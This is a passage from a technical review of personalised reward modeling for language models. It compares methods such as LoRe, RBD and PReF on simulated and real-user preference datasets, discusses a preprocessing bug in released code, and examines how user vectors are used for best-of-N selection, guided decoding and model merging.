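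All 60 users judge the same pool of 1,200 responses. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one for the high end and one for the low end of each concept. Adding more users requires no new text. If responses were instead written for each user and recorded as that user's preferences, no two users would judge the same response. A single head that detects which user a response was written for could then rank every pair correctly, so a model with no personal component could do well on the test.

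The program draws pairs of responses to the same prompt and keeps a pair only if the user's two scores differ by more than a set margin. Without this filter, tiny differences in score would decide the label even when the user is indifferent between the responses. The choices contain no noise, so the true heads rank every pair correctly.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets by whole prompt. The dataset has 14,400 comparisons, or about 240 per user, so each user sees several pairs from the same prompt. Splitting by pair would have put the same responses in both sets. With 4096 features and only 1,200 responses, a fitted model could then memorize which responses win. The untrained baseline would gain nothing from the overlap, so comparing the two would be unfair.

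### Matching fitted vectors to their users

Because the true heads are known, we can also check whether each fitted head has its highest cosine similarity with its own user's true head, which is a stricter test than prediction. Eldagla and colleagues varied how different the users had to be and ran both RBD and LoRe on the same data. RBD matched about half of the users to their true heads, far more than expected by chance. Its match rate was 16 percentage points higher than LoRe's on average, and it had the higher rate in 10 of 12 runs.

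A rate of one half is surprisingly low, given how well the fitted heads predict choices. On the split where users' own heads reached 91 per cent accuracy, a head fitted to another user reached only about 58 per cent, so the fits clearly capture something specific to each user.

Part of the explanation may be that cosine similarity gives weight to directions in which the responses hardly vary. In the earlier example of two concepts with standard deviations 1 and 0.2, users with heads (1, 1) and (1, −1) would pass the check for near-duplicates because their heads are perpendicular. Yet the second concept varies so little that they would agree on about 87 per cent of pairs, if scores are normally distributed and the concepts vary independently. A fitted vector could therefore predict one user's choices well and still be closer to the other user's head, so high accuracy on simulated users doesn't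 guarantee that the vector describes the right person.

Eldagla and colleagues also planted preferences in real data. They took difference vectors from PRISM, chose a random direction r and divided the users into a group that likes r and a group that dislikes it. For each pair, they removed the component along r and added one in the direction the user's group prefers. With 15 pairs per user and a planted component half as long as a typical difference vector, RBD's held-out accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 54 per cent when nothing was planted. The fits identified the right group for 99 per cent of users.

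Telling two opposite groups apart is much easier than telling 60 overlapping users apart. The planted preference was also very strong. If difference vectors were spread evenly over 4096 dimensions, their typical component along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, so the component along the planted direction is about 32 times the usual size. The experiment shows that 15 comparisons are enough to recover a preference that strong, but a real person's preferences may well be weaker.

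### Users played by language models

A researcher can also describe a person in words, instead of drawing a vector, and ask a language model to choose as that person would. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for PReF's Attributes data. They defined seven attributes with two opposite traits each: length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. Choosing two attributes and one trait from each gives 21 × 4 = 84 users. GPT-4o judged the 100 shared pairs for each user, following an instruction that named the two traits to prefer.

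Language models sometimes favour whichever response comes first, so Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4o every pair in both orders and averaged the two choices. An entry of ½ means that GPT-4o chose a different response when the order changed. Showing both orders doubles the number of judgments to 16,800 for a fairly small dataset, whereas a drawn vector can label any number of pairs once the responses have scores.

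The PRISM profiles that GPT-4o role-played give a participant's age, country, values, experience with chatbots and ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality. Shenfeld and colleagues took an existing response to each of 2,262 controversial prompts and had a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, revise it to suit a randomly chosen participant. GPT-4o then chose between the original and the revision. These choices are GPT-4o's guesses about what the real people behind the profiles would prefer.

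The main disadvantage of role-played users is that they have no true vector. When GPT-4o plays a user who likes formal and concise replies, it may not weight the two traits equally, or apply them in the same way to a recipe and a condolence letter. A vector similar to one of RBD's personas, with two nonzero entries out of seven, may therefore not describe its choices. When the responses don't differ in either trait, the choice probably reflects GPT-4o's default preferences, which all 84 users share. If a method fails on these users, the researcher can't tell whether the method or the role-playing caused the failure.

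Role-played users help test whether preferences can be modeled as weighted sums of scores, which simulations with randomly drawn vectors assume. Users simulated with drawn vectors will always fit a model that uses weighted sums, provided it has the right scores. GPT-4o's choices when it plays a user need not have that form, so PReF's good predictions on Attributes are some evidence that a few shared directions can describe preferences stated in words. The test still favors the method, because GPT-4o also wrote the responses and was instructed to show pairs of the same traits in them, so they differ mainly in the qualities the users were told to care about.

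Simulating users remains popular because it costs less than collecting preferences from people. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) trains a system to rewrite fact-checking explanations for different readers. It gets the preferences from language models given reader profiles, to avoid large-scale collection from people.

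## Tests on real people's preferences

A user vector is worth fitting only if it predicts a real person's choices better than a single head fitted to everyone's choices. Both should be fitted to the same comparisons, with equal care taken to prevent overfitting. Beating the original reward model does not show that the vector has captured individual preferences, because refitting the model's head to a new dataset usually improves predictions even when the refit ignores who made each choice.

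### Three datasets that record who chose

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets, PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit TLDR. PRISM's participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Community Alignment has ten times as many participants, but from far fewer countries. Reddit TLDR contains pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, each with an ID for the worker who compared them.

The number of comparisons per person limits what each dataset can show. The last column of the table below gives the standard error of one person's measured accuracy, assuming the model's true accuracy for that person is 65 per cent.

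| Dataset and experiment | People | Test comparisons per person | Error in one person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, in LoRe's test | 1,286 | about 4 | 24 points |
| PRISM, in RBD's test | 1,029 | about 15 | 12 points |
| Community Alignment, in RBD's test | 200 | about 45 | 7 points |
| Reddit TLDR, in LoRe's test | 40 | about 2,000 | 1 point |

PRISM covers the widest range of people, but it can only show whether a method helps on average, because four or even 15 test comparisons are too few to tell whether it served a particular participant well. Community Alignment has enough data to fit a short vector properly. Each of the 200 users has about 135 training comparisons after validation and test data are set aside, so by the K/(2n) rule eight unpenalised weights would add only about 0.03 to the loss. Reddit TLDR gives precise results for each rater, but it has only 40 raters, and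 they all did the same narrow task of judging summaries, which probably leaves less room for personal taste than an open conversation does.

### LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM and Reddit TLDR, using frozen features from Skywork, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. In each dataset, half of the people supplied the training data and the other half served as new users. The new PRISM users gave an average of 3.87 comparisons each for fitting their weights, and the new Reddit raters gave 50 each. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons ranked correctly, averaged over 20 random splits. For the Reddit columns, each training rater supplied 150 comparisons.

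| Method | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users | Reddit, training raters | Reddit, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 58.8 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 57.3 |
| Pooled head | 64.0 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 64.4 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

With both groups combined, LoRe scored 71.0 per cent on PRISM, compared with 62.5 for the pooled head and 58.0 for the original model. On Reddit it scored 66.5, compared with 63.7 and 56.8.

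The experiment included the right baseline, a refitted pooled head, but LoRe's result on PRISM is surprisingly good. LoRe gained ten points over the pooled head using only four yes-or-no answers from each person, which carry at most four bits of information. It was also exactly as accurate for new users as for training users, whereas PAL was almost 12 points less accurate for new users.

The Reddit gain is smaller and more plausible, though part of it may come from how the pooled head was trained. LoRe led the pooled head by 5.6 points with 100 comparisons from each training rater, and by half that with 150. The extra data improved the pooled head by 3.7 points and LoRe by only 0.9. In both settings, the pooled head had more weights (4,096) than there were training comparisons, so it could overfit badly. In the later tests of Meta Reward Modeling and Variational Reward Factorization, LoRe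 led a pooled model on Reddit by less than a point.

Bose and colleagues also found that LoRe's accuracy for new users rose as those users supplied more comparisons, while VPL's and PAL's hardly changed. We would expect this if LoRe was learning individual tastes, but also if the extra comparisons were helping it find a mixture of V's columns that suits people in general. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving every new user the training users' average weights and checking whether personal weights do better.

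### Two faults in the released code

When Eldagla and colleagues used LoRe's public code as a baseline for RBD, they found two faults in it.

The first concerns the reference direction. LoRe's code includes an optional penalty that keeps V close to the original reward model's head. To find that head, the code loads the model with a class that has no scoring layer, which discards the head's weights. It then takes the last remaining linear layer, which is inside the network's final block, and uses one column of that layer's matrix as the reward direction. Any accuracy the code reports for the "original reward model" is therefore the accuracy of an arbitrary direction.

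The second fault affects LoRe's own accuracy. The preprocessing stores the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a Python list. When the program converts both to text for the language model, the rejected response gains square brackets, quotation marks and commas. A head can then pick the preferred response by detecting the brackets. Held-out comparisons contain the same clue, so testing on them doesn't expose the problem. All of V's columns also converge on the direction that detects the brackets, so weighting them differently for each user makes no difference.

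After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and removed 151 of 12,999 conversation turns that had no rejected response, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59, the same level as the original reward model.

This account comes from the developers of a competing method. They also say that LoRe's authors told them privately that the preprocessing fault affected the published accuracies. The LoRe paper gives the 71.0 per cent figure without a correction.

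However, the fault doesn't fully explain the published table. A pooled head can detect brackets as easily as LoRe can, so it should also have scored about 98 per cent if the released preprocessing had produced that table. It scored 62.5, and LoRe scored 71.0. The original reward model's row doesn't fit the first fault either. An arbitrary internal direction should rank about half of the comparisons correctly, but the published figure is 58.0, close to the 59.0 that Eldagla and colleagues measured with the real head. The published table was probably produced with code that differed from the released version, and it is unclear how.

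Another reason to doubt the 71.0 is that LoRe did slightly worse than a pooled model on new PRISM users in the same later tests. The published PRISM result should therefore not count as evidence that four comparisons are enough to personalise a reward model. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun the Reddit experiment, so their findings are not evidence for or against its result.

### Personal terms against the population direction

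RBD provides the right baseline automatically, because setting its personal deviations to zero leaves a pooled head from the same fit.

Eldagla and colleagues ran RBD and the corrected LoRe on the 200 Community Alignment users with K = 1, 5, 8, 10 and 20, using five random seeds for each. The original reward model ranked 64.0 per cent of held-out comparisons correctly. RBD was 3.0 points better than the original model at every K. LoRe was 3.2 points worse than the original model when K was 5 or more, and 0.4 points worse at K = 1, where its simplex constraint gives every user the same head.

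Overfitting explains most of the gap between the two methods. LoRe ranked 99.5 per cent of its training comparisons correctly but only 61 per cent of the test comparisons, while RBD's figures were 72.5 and 67 per cent. At K = 8, V has 32,768 entries, more than the roughly 27,000 comparisons in the training data. RBD penalises large heads, with penalty strengths chosen on validation data. Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe without its own penalty, which they describe as its most favourable setting. The comparison shows that the shared directions need a penalty, but it isn't evidence that signed weights or a separate population term work better on real people.

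More importantly, RBD's improvement came entirely from the population direction. Adding the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. A head fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a head fitted to somebody else, whereas for simulated users, the user's own head was 40 points better.

Eldagla and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lack of improvement. The first was that the penalty on the personal terms was too strong for them to help. They varied the penalty from 16 down to zero, and no setting produced a gain. With no penalty, the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.12 ± 0.24 points, although training still stopped once validation performance levelled off, which can keep the terms small even without a penalty. The second was that users had supplied too few comparisons. But the personal terms didn't help either the 141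 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

They also tested adaptation to new users, which is the main practical use of a short vector. They fitted V and the population direction to 140 users, froze both, and learned only a personal deviation for each of the other 60. The original reward model ranked 63.8 per cent of these new users' comparisons correctly.

| Comparisons from each new user | Population direction only | With a personal term | Difference in points |
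|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The population direction gained almost as much on people whose data were not used to fit it as on those whose data were. Adding a personal term never improved on it. The differences are too uncertain to show that adaptation did harm, but in this experiment a product could have used the population direction for every new user without doing worse.

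With 25 comparisons, the adapted model is 2.5 points better than the original reward model, but the whole gain comes from the shared refit. A developer who compared only these two models would have wrongly concluded that the personalisation had worked.

### What the population direction contains

The population direction predicts choices better than the original head on both datasets, with accuracy on PRISM rising from 59.0 to 63.3 per cent. The two directions are almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment, but they rank responses in similar ways, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.75 between their scores. As with the simulated users, this can happen when the heads differ mainly along directions in which responses hardly vary.

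Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two random halves and fitted a population direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92, and the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices within 0.2 points of that half's own direction. Groups with nearly the same preferences can therefore have very different fitted heads, so a low similarity between two users' heads is poor evidence that the users disagree.

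The learned preference doesn't transfer fully between datasets. The PRISM direction ranked 59.8 per cent of Community Alignment comparisons correctly, fewer than the original head's 63.6 per cent. The result of a refit may therefore depend on the prompts, the responses and the instructions to participants as well as on what people want.

The population's preferences are also hard to describe in words. Of the 11 concepts that Eldagla and colleagues tried, "confidence" was the most similar to the direction, with a similarity of only 0.077. That is about five times the typical value for a random direction, but it accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the direction's squared length. Response length explains very little, since always choosing the response with more words gave 50.8 per cent accuracy.

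The concept directions can change depending on which language model writes the contrasting examples. When two models wrote examples for six concepts from identical prompts, the resulting directions had an average similarity of 0.67. For "repetition" the similarity was −0.25, so the two directions were slightly opposed. A finding that users value a concept such as diversity might therefore change if a different model wrote the examples.

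The paper also reports a separate fit on the same 200 users, in which the population direction scored 70.5 per cent on Community Alignment. That is almost seven points above the original head, compared with three in the main experiment. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference, because changing the seed in the main experiment changed RBD's gain by only about 0.4 points. The unexplained difference leaves the size of the shared gain uncertain, but it is not evidence that personal terms helped.

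### What the null result leaves open

Eldagla and colleagues present their result as a limit on what RBD can recover and don't conclude that individual preferences are absent. Their main evidence that RBD could have found such preferences is that it recovered opposing tastes they planted in PRISM's features. Whether the planted taste was for confidence, for fluency or along a random direction, a separate head for each user reached about 88 per cent, while one head for everyone stayed at 57 per cent.

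The planted tastes were all very strong, so the test doesn't show how weak a taste can be before RBD misses it. The researchers also inserted these tastes directly into the features, bypassing the backbone. In reality, the backbone has to detect what people care about before any head can use it.

The backbone may well be the obstacle. All the RBD experiments used Skywork, a reward model trained to produce one score for everyone, so its features may lack information that matters only to some people. Testing this would require repeating the experiments with an ordinary language model, or with features trained on many users' choices, as in RFM.

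A linear head also can't represent every consistent preference. Suppose someone likes detail in answers about work and dislikes it in casual conversation. If the features encode detail the same way for both kinds of prompt, half of the comparisons push the weight on detail up and half push it down. The fitted weight is then near zero, although the person's choices are perfectly predictable.

The shared directions may also limit the test on new users. In the tuned model, the penalty on personal deviations was 1,000 times as strong as the penalty on the population direction, so the shared directions (the columns of V) may capture little about how people differ, and a new user's comparisons can't add a direction that V lacks.

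An average over users can also hide a benefit to a few. If personal terms raised accuracy by five points for one user in fifty and did nothing for the rest, the average would rise by 0.1 points, well within the uncertainty of the Community Alignment result. Such cases are harder to find in this sample because it includes only people with at least 50 comparisons and English-language data, and the language requirement excludes most differences between language communities.

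Meta Reward Modeling and Variational Reward Factorization beat pooled models at predicting real people's preferences, by 0.7 to 1.4 points on the best comparable figures. These gains don't contradict RBD's result, since the methods and most of the data differ, and some of the improvement may come from a better shared model. Together, the experiments suggest that short vectors on today's features improve accuracy by about a point at best over a properly fitted pooled model.

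### Benchmarks built from stated criteria

Other recent tests report much larger effects of personalisation, but the preferences in them come from written criteria or simulated users.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,830 questions, each asked by a different user. For each question, the source dataset, LaMP-QA, lists several points that a good answer for that user should cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, wrote one response that covers these points and another that avoids them. The users never chose between the two responses. A reward model is correct if it gives a higher score to the response that covers the points.

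The benchmark requires the two responses to be equally good apart from the personal points. Human raters gave the preferred responses 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for covering those points and the rejected ones about 1.5. But they also rated the rejected responses 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. A model with no information about the user can therefore do better than chance, and many in the table do. The table gives percentage accuracy in the benchmark's three subject areas, where the margins of error are about three points.

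| Model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model, fine-tuned | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 |
| Skywork V2, 8B, as released | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

VPL beats the fine-tuned pooled model by six to ten points in two of the three areas, but the pooled model is too weak a baseline for this to be good evidence for personalisation. Ma and colleagues trained the pooled and personalised models on data from Chatbot Arena, and the released Skywork model beat the pooled model by seven to eleven points with no further training. Each user also appears only once in the benchmark, so no method could fit a vector to a person's earlier comparisons in the usual way, and the researchers had to modify the personalised methods to run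 them. Gemini's lead should also be treated with some caution because the same model wrote the responses.

Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark is better than earlier ones at predicting which reward models lead to good responses. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the responses produced when each was used to choose responses or to train a language model. Another language model judged the quality. The rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37, compared with at most 0.14 for a benchmark based on PRISM. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so these results only weakly support the claim.

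Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, study a model that is closer to the low-rank form. It has K heads, called experts, on a frozen backbone, and a small network called a router gives them simplex weights that depend on the prompt:

r(x,y) = π₁(x) (v₁ · e) + … + π_K(x) (v_K · e)

The researchers found that ordinary training makes the experts nearly interchangeable, and the router gives them almost equal weights for every prompt. They added three penalties to prevent this. The first favours giving most of the weight to a few experts on each prompt, the second keeps all experts in use across prompts, and the third reduces the correlation between different experts' score gaps. To adapt the model, they froze the experts and retrained the router on 50 comparisons.

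Their main test uses seven RPR attributes, such as humour and scientific rigour, as stand-ins for users. The table gives overall accuracy after adaptation for three versions of the experiment. The first two train the experts on a general preference dataset, each with a different backbone. The third uses votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

| Method | General data, 3B backbone | General data, 8B backbone | LMArena data, 3B backbone |
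|---|---|---|---|
| Single head, not adapted | 45.2 | 43.7 | 62.9 |
| HyRe | 49.5 | 47.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary experts | 53.5 | 65.9 | 78.7 |
| Sparse experts | 72.1 | 80.2 | 79.2 |

The sparse experts do far better than the alternatives when trained on the general data. When they are trained on LMArena votes, the three adaptive methods perform about equally well, with HyRe slightly ahead. The benefit of separating the experts therefore depends heavily on the training data.

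The single head in this table isn't fitted to the 50 comparisons, so the experiment lacks a needed baseline. Refitting the head to the same comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from having separate experts and how much from learning the attribute. The adapted part is also the router, a neural network with 128 hidden units, rather than a short user vector.

Shared directions trained without user identities may capture differences between requests rather than between users. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to describe the prompts that activate each expert, and the descriptions included requests for code, competition mathematics, legal advice and harmful content. The test does not show that these kinds of request correspond to different kinds of people. Real users could differ in ways that have little to do with the subject of their questions. The only user-level test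 used simulated PersonalLLM users, and adaptation raised the accuracy of the sparse experts by 2.5 points and lowered that of ordinary experts by 0.7.

### Reading what a user wrote

A user's history can also include earlier questions and explanations, which may reveal more about their preferences than a few choices between responses do. For example, someone who has asked about vegan recipes three times probably wants the next recipe to be vegan, even if they have never compared two responses.

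Ma and colleagues retrieved up to ten of each user's earlier questions and added them directly to the reward models' prompts, which made the models less accurate. Their explanation is that developers train reward models on prompts and responses alone, so a long list of old questions is unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then trained another model, a planner, to read the history and predict the points the user would want the answer to cover. Giving the reward models these points removed the drop in accuracy and often made them more accurate than they were without a history.

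The planner's output serves the same purpose as a user vector, but it changes with each question. A fixed vector could record that someone likes detailed answers, though it couldn't easily record that they need an egg substitute for a particular recipe. However, unlike a final-layer vector, the method requires running a language model over the history for every new question and having the reward model process each response again with the predicted points in its prompt.

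The planner's training data contained the correct points for thousands of other questions, so its success shows that histories can help predict criteria of this kind, but not how often those criteria decide which response a person would pick. SynthesizeMe, Ryan and colleagues' method for turning a user's past choices into a written persona, had less favourable results. On Personalized RewardBench, it beat the fine-tuned pooled model by 0.7 to 1.5 points, less than the margins of error.

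## From a user's vector to a response

A fitted vector changes what a user reads only when some procedure uses the personal reward to choose or generate text. The most direct way is to train a separate language model on each user's reward, but this takes far too much compute for a large number of users. Methods that need less compute choose among finished responses, steer the model as it generates text, or blend a few models trained in advance.

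### Choosing among finished responses

In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N responses to the prompt and the user sees the one with the highest personal reward. Suppose N = 3 and the responses are the detailed response A, the warm response B, and a response C with no detail and slightly more warmth than B. The table gives their scores under four heads. The last two heads are the penalised fits from earlier, each based on the single answer "B over A".

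| Response | Detail, warmth | Common head (1, 0.3) | User's true head (0.5, 0.9) | Fit pulled towards zero (−0.24, 0.47) | Fit pulled towards the average (0.73, 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0 | **2.00** | 1.00 | −0.48 | 1.46 |
| B | 1, 2 | 1.60 | **2.30** | 0.70 | **2.43** |
| C | 0, 2.2 | 0.66 | 1.98 | **1.03** | 1.87 |

The common head selects A for everyone, although this user prefers B. The fit pulled towards the population average selects B. The fit pulled towards zero ranks two of the three pairs correctly but selects C, because its weights wrongly imply that the user dislikes detail. Best-of-N returns only the top-ranked response, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that scores well because of an error in the fitted vector. Held-out accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the chosen response.

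Because the reward is linear, the program computes each response's K component scores only once and reweights them for each user. With N = 64, K = 8 and 4096 features, computing the component scores takes about 2.1 million multiplications, in addition to 64 passes through the backbone. Ranking the whole pool for another user vector takes only 512 more multiplications. This saving is of limited use in an ordinary chatbot, since two users seldom send the same prompt. It matters when a user adjusts their vector and wants a new choice, or when the program has to rank the same pool for many users. Generating the N responses, only one of which is shown, still takes the most computation.

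### Steering the model as it writes

Reward-guided decoding writes a single response and applies the reward at every token. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, use a version that takes the language model's most probable next tokens and picks the token t with the highest value of

log π(t | text so far) + λ r_u(text so far, followed by t)

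Here π is the language model's probability and λ sets the strength of the reward. Suppose the model gives one continuation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. The first adds one unit of detail and the second one unit of warmth, so the user with head (0.5, 0.9) gives the second 0.4 more reward. The first leads by log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 in log-probability. The program keeps the first continuation with λ = 1 and switches to the second with λ = 2.

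Doubling the user vector has the same effect as doubling λ, so the vector's length matters here, whereas in best-of-N only its direction does. Rezk and colleagues had to tune λ separately for every trained reward model, because even models trained by the same algorithm produced rewards of different sizes.

The K scores of a partial response can again work for any user, but only until two users' texts diverge. After that, each user needs separate passes through the backbone. With ten candidate tokens at each step, a 200-token response requires scoring 2,000 partial texts.

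A reward model trained on finished responses may also misjudge half a sentence. A developer can instead train a network to predict the average reward the response will have once the language model finishes it in its usual way. Because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, K such predictions, one for each column of V, are enough for all users. Shenfeld and colleagues used a method of this kind, value augmented sampling, for PReF's PRISM experiments and best-of-N for the Attributes data.

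### Blending models trained on each direction

A developer can also do the expensive training in advance, by tuning one copy of the language model on each column of V. In the idealised form of RLHF, copy k gives a response a probability π_k proportional to π exp(βr_k), where r_k is the k-th component score. If the user's weights sum to one, it follows that the ideal model for that user is

π_u(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ × π₂(y|x)^w₂ × … × π_K(y|x)^w_K

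So combining the rewards linearly corresponds to taking a weighted geometric mean of the K models' probabilities. In practice, developers usually average the models' parameters with the same weights, which leaves only one model to run. This only approximates the geometric mean, because a network's output isn't linear in its parameters. Each user requires one weighted sum over K full sets of parameters, plus the memory to hold the result.

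*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) tests whether inferred reward weights make good merging coefficients. Its method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, uses the weights directly as the coefficients. The paper also tries scoring every candidate model with the inferred reward and keeping the best. The highest-scoring candidate was always a single unmerged model, across seven personas, six amounts of feedback (10 to 500) and three random draws of that feedback.

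The reward's linearity may explain this. If a merged model's average component scores lie between those of the models it combines, its average reward can't exceed that of the best of them. But average reward doesn't measure how far a model has moved from the original, which the formula above includes. *The Missing Coefficients* also warns that a higher inferred reward doesn't establish which model's responses the persona would prefer.

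### PReF's study with human raters

Shenfeld and colleagues tested best-of-N with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science or engineering at Harvard and MIT. The volunteers each saw 30 prompts with two responses per prompt, and chose one response or neither. PReF's uncertainty rule selected the first 15 comparisons, which were used to fit the volunteer's vector. The other 15 used random prompts and tested the result. The volunteers did not know that the task had two parts.

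In the test comparisons, one response was the default answer from the 2024 model GPT-4o. Since the researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, they had it revise that answer many times, each time to fit a random pair of traits such as "formal" and "humorous". They then used the fitted vector to pick one of the revisions. The shared reward functions came from the simulated Attributes users, so no human choices had shaped them.

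The personalised response won 67 per cent of the time, counting "neither" as a tie, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6. That interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give, which fits the variation between volunteers. Some nearly always preferred the personalised response, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their small set of traits may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about. The paper's histogram of individual results covers only 25 of the 28 volunteers, and the paper doesn't explain why.

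These volunteers preferred the selected revisions to GPT-4o's first answer, but the study doesn't show that this was because each vector was fitted to the individual. Most people might enjoy a livelier second draft, and a vector fitted to all the volunteers together might have picked revisions that did just as well. Showing each volunteer some revisions chosen with another person's vector would have tested this. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a pooled reward model only in the simulated experiments, where PReF's win rate was higher by over 25 per cent on Attributes and around 10 per cent on PRISM.

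### Whether better prediction gives better responses

Most papers on user vectors report how well a method predicts choices and assume that better prediction will lead to better responses. Rezk and colleagues tested that assumption in a study first posted in December 2025. They compared methods including LoRe, PReF and VPL on three measures:

- Reward accuracy is the usual held-out accuracy of the personal reward.
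- Policy accuracy also uses held-out pairs, but ranks them by the decoding score, summed over all tokens. It therefore includes the language model's own probabilities.
- Behavioural alignment compares newly generated text with what the user actually wrote. One of its measures is ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.

The last measure requires text written by the users, so Rezk and colleagues built the Pref-LaMP dataset from researchers' abstracts and titles. The task is to write a title for an abstract, and each comparison pairs the researcher's own title with the title of a similar abstract. The dataset has 485 training users and 126 new ones, with about 49 comparisons per user.

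Kendall's τ shows how similarly two measures rank the methods. It is 1 if the orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The τ between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31 on Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, depending on the size of the language model. On Pref-LaMP, the correlation with ROUGE-1 was −0.11 to −0.15 for reward accuracy and −0.02 to −0.16 for policy accuracy.

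These correlations rest on only eight or nine methods. With eight methods, τ between two unrelated measures would typically differ from zero by about 0.3 by chance, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The individual results in the table are more informative. They are for Pref-LaMP with a language model of 7 billion parameters, and are percentages except for ROUGE-1, which is on a scale of 0 to 100. "Own verdict" is how often the reward model scored the response it had guided above an unguided one. LoRe-Alt is a version of LoRe that alternates between updating the shared part and the user weights.

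| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy | Own verdict | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | 45.5 |
| One reward for everyone | 85.0 | 69.1 | 99.9 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6 | 71.0 | 73.7 | 46.0 |
| LoRe-Alt | 85.0 | 66.5 | 96.3 | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6 | 67.8 | 48.4 | 37.6 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | – | 48.9 |

LoRe was 19 points less accurate than the common reward, but the two led to equally good titles. LoRe-Alt matched the common reward's accuracy but led to worse titles, though its results varied widely between training runs. The common reward scored the responses it guided higher 99.9 per cent of the time, but their ROUGE-1 rose by only half a point. A win rate is therefore almost no evidence of quality when the same reward model guides and judges the responses.

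The best titles came from a method with no reward model. It put eight of the user's earlier comparisons, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, into the prompt. With a model of half a billion parameters, the method did slightly worse than no guidance, but with models of 3 billion parameters or more it beat every reward-guided method. Rezk and colleagues recommend that practitioners use it instead of personal reward models.

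LoRe did well in one setting, the Reddit summaries, where its policy accuracy was about 81 per cent at every model size. The unguided language models reached 62 to 65 per cent, and most other personalised methods scored lower than the unguided models. However, Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this version of the data as binary and stylistic, which makes users much easier to sort than people with varied tastes.

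On PRISM, the common reward predicted new users' choices better than any of the personal rewards. Although VPL's reward accuracy was almost ten points lower than the common reward's, its policy accuracy was similar, with both between 64 and 66 per cent. Rezk and colleagues call this an inversion of the ranking, but the test used one comparison from each of 139 people, so each figure could be off by about four points by chance.

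Pref-LaMP is also a doubtful test of personal taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can do well by checking whether the title fits the abstract, whoever wrote it. LoRe and the common reward had nearly identical ROUGE-1 scores at all four model sizes, which suggests that the choice of reward hardly affected the wording. Rezk and colleagues also used small reward models and trained them without starting from an existing reward model, which may have put LoRe at a disadvantage. The study is good evidence that a developer should evaluate the responses themselves. It doesn't show that user vectors fail under best-of-N, which Rezk and colleagues did not test because they consider it too slow.

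### Choosing from 64 candidates on XRec

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) fills that gap by comparing methods on XRec, a dataset in which a language model explains why a product or place suits a particular user of Amazon, Yelp or Google. Given a summary of the user's profile, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 64 explanations for each prompt, and each method picked one. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the chosen text and the user's own.

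One of the methods compared is the researchers' own, a network of 2.8 million parameters that takes the language model's final-layer features for the request, the profile and the candidate as input and predicts the candidate's ROUGE-L. It has no parameters for individual users. PReF, LoRe, PAL and VPL used the same features and about the same number of parameters. LoRe used K = 8 and PReF used K = 16. Each user's comparisons came from up to eight earlier interactions, and the candidate closer to the user's own text counted as preferred. GPO, another method in the test, takes a user's labelled examples as input each time instead of fitting a vector.

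| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranker without user parameters (the researchers' own) | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
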